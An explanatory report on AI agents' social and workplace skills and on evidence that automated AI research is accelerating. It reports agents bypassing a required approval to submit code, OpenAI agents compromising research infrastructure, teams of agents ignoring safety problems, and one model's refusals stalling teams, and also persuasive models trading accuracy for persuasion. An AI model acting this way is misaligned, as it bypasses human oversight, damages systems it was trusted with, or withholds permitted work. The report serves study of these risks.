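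### Why AI can persuade people and still be a poor colleague

AI is already better than skilled people at conversations meant to change someone's mind. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The listeners were real people, so the results avoid the problem of simulated people.

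An earlier experiment suggests how AI persuades people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive models were those that used the most facts and evidence, although the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. A model can therefore be very persuasive without much insight into the person it is talking to, by drawing on wide knowledge and producing arguments faster than any human debater.

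Working as a colleague requires more than persuasion does. A persuader talks to one person with one aim, and can rely on the conversation and what it already knows. A colleague in a company has to deal with several people who want different things, and may have to wait for a busy coworker to supply some of the facts. A good colleague also often has to say nothing, whereas a persuader gains by saying more. Models that are good at finding something to say may therefore be especially likely to make an offer too early or hint at a secret.

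Researchers score persuasion and workplace skills differently, which widens the gap between them. Persuasion studies measure the average effect, so a fundraiser who gets money from 15 people in 100 is excellent compared with one who gets it from 5, despite 85 refusals. Workplace tests usually require an agent to pass every check, so an agent that rarely fails any single check can still fail many of its workdays. Much of the gap disappears when both skills are compared with people's, because agents also did better than the professionals on most CoworkerBench checks. The clearest exception is discretion, where the agents had no measurable lead.

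### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly run several agents together, and agents could work with each other more easily than with people, especially when they are copies of one model. Early results did not support this. Khatua and colleagues gave pairs of agents different features to add to the same software, where their changes could conflict. The pairs' success rate was 30% lower than when one agent did both jobs. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke commitments, and were wrong about what their partner was doing. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

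In *SWE-Team-Bench*, Wang, Yuan and Jiang (2026) studied teams of four or five agents that each act for a different person. One writes the code, another reviews it, a third approves changes to particular files, and a fourth tests and submits the result. In some teams, a fifth must approve the work for security, quality or release. Each agent has private information, and none can do the whole job. The instructions describe the whole approval process, whereas in CoworkerBench the agent often has to find out whose approval it needs.

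Teams of GPT-6.1 Sol completed every required step in 78.4% of the 250 scenarios, but their code fixed the problem in only 35.2%. Part of this gap comes from a flaw in the benchmark. The shortened files that the agents edited began with a comment that does not exist in the real software, and many submissions failed because they included lines from that comment. The code results therefore understate the teams' programming ability, and the gap is only weak evidence of poor cooperation.

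Another fault in the setup was more informative. In 150 scenarios per model, an additional agent had to approve the change, but the software did not give it all the records it needed. Claude Opus 5.5 usually refused to approve without them, and in 114 scenarios its team ran out of turns, although successful teams typically needed only 13. GPT-6.1 Sol refused in 52 scenarios, and in 49 of them the agent in charge of submission sent the code without the required approval. A sensible employee would probably have reported the missing records and asked who could make an exception.

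Adding agents can also make each one less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) investigated why teams sometimes act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in a team checking less and more often ignoring problems or passing them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

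People behave in a similar way. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it. Agents may have learned this habit from human writing, or each may assume that another agent has the job when the instructions don't assign it to anyone. In either case, the remedy is to make somebody responsible, as human organisations do.

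Good organisation can make up for some missing social skill. For example, a harness could reliably block every offer to a customer until the sales manager's approval is on file, but only after someone had recognised that the rule exists. Discretion is harder to automate, because a program can search an outgoing message for a name but will miss a hint that reveals a secret without using any forbidden words.

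### Whether intelligence began with social life

These weaknesses matter more if social skill is a foundation of general intelligence than if it is one ability among many. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that primates became intelligent mainly because they lived in groups. Finding food often takes little ingenuity, but a rival in the same group can anticipate a plan and respond to it, so whenever one primate becomes more intelligent, the others have a harder time competing with it. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar later found that primates whose neocortex (the outer part of the brain) is larger relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups.

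The evidence from brains is disputed. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien et al., 2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicts brain size better than group living does. Fruit-eaters have to remember where and when food ripens, which may take more brainpower than Humphrey assumed.

Comparisons of children with apes give the social view better support. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. Both groups got about 68% right on physical problems involving space, quantity and causes. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got 74% right and the chimpanzees 36%. The researchers proposed that humans are born with a special talent for learning from others, which later lets them acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge, including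 mathematics.

The same result can support the view that social skill is a specialised ability, since the children were far ahead in one area and level in the other. Research on autism also supports this view. When Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave children the Sally test in 1985, 16 of 20 autistic children failed it, while 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, although the autistic children had higher average scores on tests of general ability. Many autistic people do pass such tests, especially at older ages, and some researchers attribute part of the difficulty to the language skills the tests require. But the study shows that people who are better at other kinds of reasoning can still be worse at theory of mind.

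CoworkerBench provides similar evidence about machines. Across 15 models, an index of general capability correlated at 0.87 with performance on most of the checks but at only 0.30 with keeping confidences. The second figure comes from just 36 checks, on which the graders also agreed least, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out six of the models. If the difference holds up, most of the skills a colleague needs improve with general capability, but discretion may need separate training.

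Even if human intelligence began with social life, a machine need not acquire intelligence the same way. Pre-training already gives language models much of what children learn from other people, and lacking a social life or a body has not kept them from proving new mathematical results. But much of what a newcomer learns at work isn't written down, such as which decisions belong to the sales manager and which confidential matters everyone already knows about. People pick this up from colleagues' reactions over weeks or months, so an agent would need to interpret those reactions and remember them long-term.

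## Whether automated AI research could supply what is missing

A coding agent that cannot learn from its colleagues' reactions might still help to invent a system that can. The argument for this indirect route to general intelligence has five steps:

1. Coding agents automate the engineering in AI research, such as writing training code and repairing failed runs.
2. They then automate the rest, including the design of experiments and the choice of ideas.
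3. AI research becomes much faster.
4. Faster research finds methods for the capacities that today's agents lack, such as lasting learning or discretion.
5. The first automated researcher therefore does not need those capacities itself.

Agents that edit their own harness already do something similar on a small scale, but these researchers would change the models too.

### How much of the work agents do now

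The most detailed figures on the first step come from OpenAI. In October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. This may be because much monitoring consists of recognising familiar problems, while serving code probably has to be correct and very fast on particular chips.

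OpenAI explained in September that an AI classifier reads records of researchers' sessions and judges whether the agent succeeded. The company sorts tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, and leaves out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It published averages but not the sessions, so outsiders cannot check the classifier's judgement. Leaving out uncertain cases probably removes many tasks with no clear right answer, which would make the agents look better. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so 46% is not the share of all research that agents can do. But if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the rise since March understates the improvement.

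Researchers certainly use agents heavily. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October the figure was $2,400. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. For every day of human work in August, agents worked 3.1 days. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The first step of the argument is therefore well under way, although agents still fail or need help on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

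### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents make 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days become 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days. It is about 3.6 times faster, not ten. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

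S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if the agents did their share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed fivefold. The rest of the work, which took 20% of the original time, now takes 71% of the 28 days.

Kwa, first author on METR's time-horizon study, applies similar reasoning to programming. If other work is a strict bottleneck, researchers who used to spend half their time on it can at most double their code output, however fast programming becomes. A company whose output rises by much more than that is probably writing code it would not have bothered with before, so lines of code are a poor measure of research progress.

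Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same steps in the same proportions, but researchers with plenty of help can change their methods. For example, they can design smaller experiments or have an agent look for bugs before a run instead of discovering them afterwards. These changes matter most for computing power, which OpenAI expects to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

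Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a formula that allows for such substitution. In it, the speed at which a company finds better methods depends equally on researchers' labour L and computing power for experiments C:

speed = √(L × C)

With C fixed, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the speed, and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the speed. Each extra unit of labour adds less speed than the last, but speed can keep increasing without limit.

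Cotra starts from a company whose overall progress has doubled and estimates how much more productive AI must have made its researchers. If better methods and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and only the methods sped up, the methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. By the formula, that takes nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate is that AI must now be making them about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The similarity between the two figures is encouraging but weak evidence, because people are not good at judging how long their work would have taken without a tool, and different assumptions about compute would change Cotra's estimate a lot.

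### Long training runs and the choice of ideas

Some experiments take months to run, no matter how well an agent prepares them. Suppose a company spends two months preparing a large training run and four months running it. If agents make the preparation ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 6 months to 4.2, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Companies can avoid much of the wait by testing ideas on small models first. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much progress depends on methods that only work at large scale and so need long runs.

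Good research judgement reduces the number of tests needed to find an idea that works. If one of ten ideas works, a researcher who tests them in random order needs 5.5 tests on average to find it, while a researcher with perfect judgement would test it first. Judgement hardly matters when a test costs a few cents, because an agent can try all ten ideas, but it matters a great deal when each test occupies thousands of chips for a month.

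The second step of the argument has less support than the first. OpenAI divides AI research into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of its agents has grown in every phase, but high-level planning remains a minimal share of the text they write. That share is a crude measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence. OpenAI also states directly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up.

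Companies also need agents they can trust. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. The restriction slowed work on Astra, the strongest model, and its share of the computing power fell by a further 59%. Researchers moved to other models and used about 85% of the computing power this freed.

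### What METR found at Anthropic

The third step, that research as a whole gets faster, is harder to check from outside a company. In autumn 2026, METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

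The main published evidence comes from an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

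Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the company's public models could see that pattern.

A faster pace does not by itself show that AI caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, contribute highly significant work to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

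Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods and details of the bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters more to the indirect argument than the doubling does, but the public cannot see the analysis behind it.

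Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power also grows faster. That inference is sound if AI labour caused most of the doubling, but this premise rests on METR's guess. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow research later.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. Because expected progress counts, the company could meet the threshold before the rate has doubled.

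In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version of the same report, which was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

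At the start of November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models rather than on observations of current models. The company had some reason to avoid this admission, so it deserves weight. But it is partly a forecast and does not confirm that AI had already doubled the pace of research.

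### A sudden improvement in prediction

Pretraining loss provides a different kind of evidence. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so it falls as the model gets better at predicting text. In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

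*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to data from 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

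Human research could also explain this change. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. OpenAI had also struggled to scale up pre-training during those years. Once it solved that problem, it could apply its saved-up ideas and spare computing power in quick succession. Loss would then fall steeply for a while even if agents had contributed nothing.

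The measurement also has weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the sample of code is small and that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have affected the comparison. Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 149 on a capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning and includes Anthropic's own loss curve.

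Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the sharp break does not appear in two broader measures, Epoch AI's index and METR's own. METR tentatively explains this by suggesting that some models gain more than others from using additional output tokens to reason at greater length. A model that predicts OpenAI's code better has not necessarily become better at seeing or at keeping a secret.

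### From well-specified tasks to the missing capacities

The fourth step requires research to speed up in areas where agents are weak, but most of the measurements come from areas where they are strong. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming, but none on WeirdML V2. This benchmark also tests coding, but it gives a model only five attempts to submit a working program and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the acceleration may not extend to all of programming.

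Continual learning looks like the easiest of the missing capacities for an automated researcher to work on. An agent can invent a way of updating a model's weights and test it on a benchmark such as *Continual-ARC* entirely in software. Testing whether an agent keeps improving over six months in a real job would take longer, though companies could run many such trials at once.

Perception has improved quickly, and researchers can score much of it automatically with labelled pictures or simulated rooms. Handling objects is slower to study because robots record experience in real time. One robot would need six weeks of continuous operation to collect 1,000 hours of data. A thousand robots could do it in an hour, but better algorithms don't speed up the factories that would have to build them. Better methods could reduce the amount of robot data needed, as V-JEPA 2 did by learning mostly from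 internet video. The need for physical data may therefore slow progress on tasks such as laundry for some time without stopping it.

Social skill fits the argument least well, because no program can reliably score discretion. An automated researcher could optimise an agent's behaviour towards simulated colleagues, but the agent might only learn what other language models tolerate. Real colleagues give better feedback, but they give it slowly, and a company can't rerun the same week with the same people. Reward models can partly get round this if people supply enough good judgements about discretion.

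None of this shows that agents have already helped improve these capacities. Performance in robotics and on freelance projects has improved quickly in 2026, but no published study separates the contribution of automated research from that of larger models, more data and human ideas.

The fifth step can also become circular, because an agent may need some lasting memory and social skill before it can take over the research meant to supply them. A researcher has to remember last month's failed experiments, for example, and ask the colleague who knows why a run crashed. People can fill these gaps in the meantime, as they do now, and METR's estimate suggests that research can still speed up a good deal. But as long as people are needed, their share of the work limits the total speedup, by Amdahl's law.

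### Forecasts

One of the milestones used by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to forecast when this milestone will be reached from how much AI speeds up those engineers. They estimate how quickly the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles and extend the trend. For example, if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every four months, they will work 5 times as fast in a year. The forecaster still has to decide how large the speed-up must be before the engineers become dispensable.

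A later milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

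Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress soon, and that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel had previously argued that the lack of learning on the job would hold AI back.

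Davidson accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is much less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. He describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, that labour must produce more research despite limited computing power, and that research must produce better models even though ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the gains across the three stages outweigh the losses. He finds the first stage much stronger than he had thought and the other two only somewhat stronger, and concludes that it "could go either way". Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects automation to make it two to three times as fast.

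Several of these forecasters changed their minds because of the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. If Anthropic's past rate of progress was unusually slow, or its index overstates the recent rise, their forecasts would all be too early for the same reason. The forecasts are also mostly about when machines will take over AI research, a narrower milestone than general intelligence. A superhuman AI researcher might arrive in 2027 and still need a year of trials in real offices to learn whether its latest model can keep information confidential.
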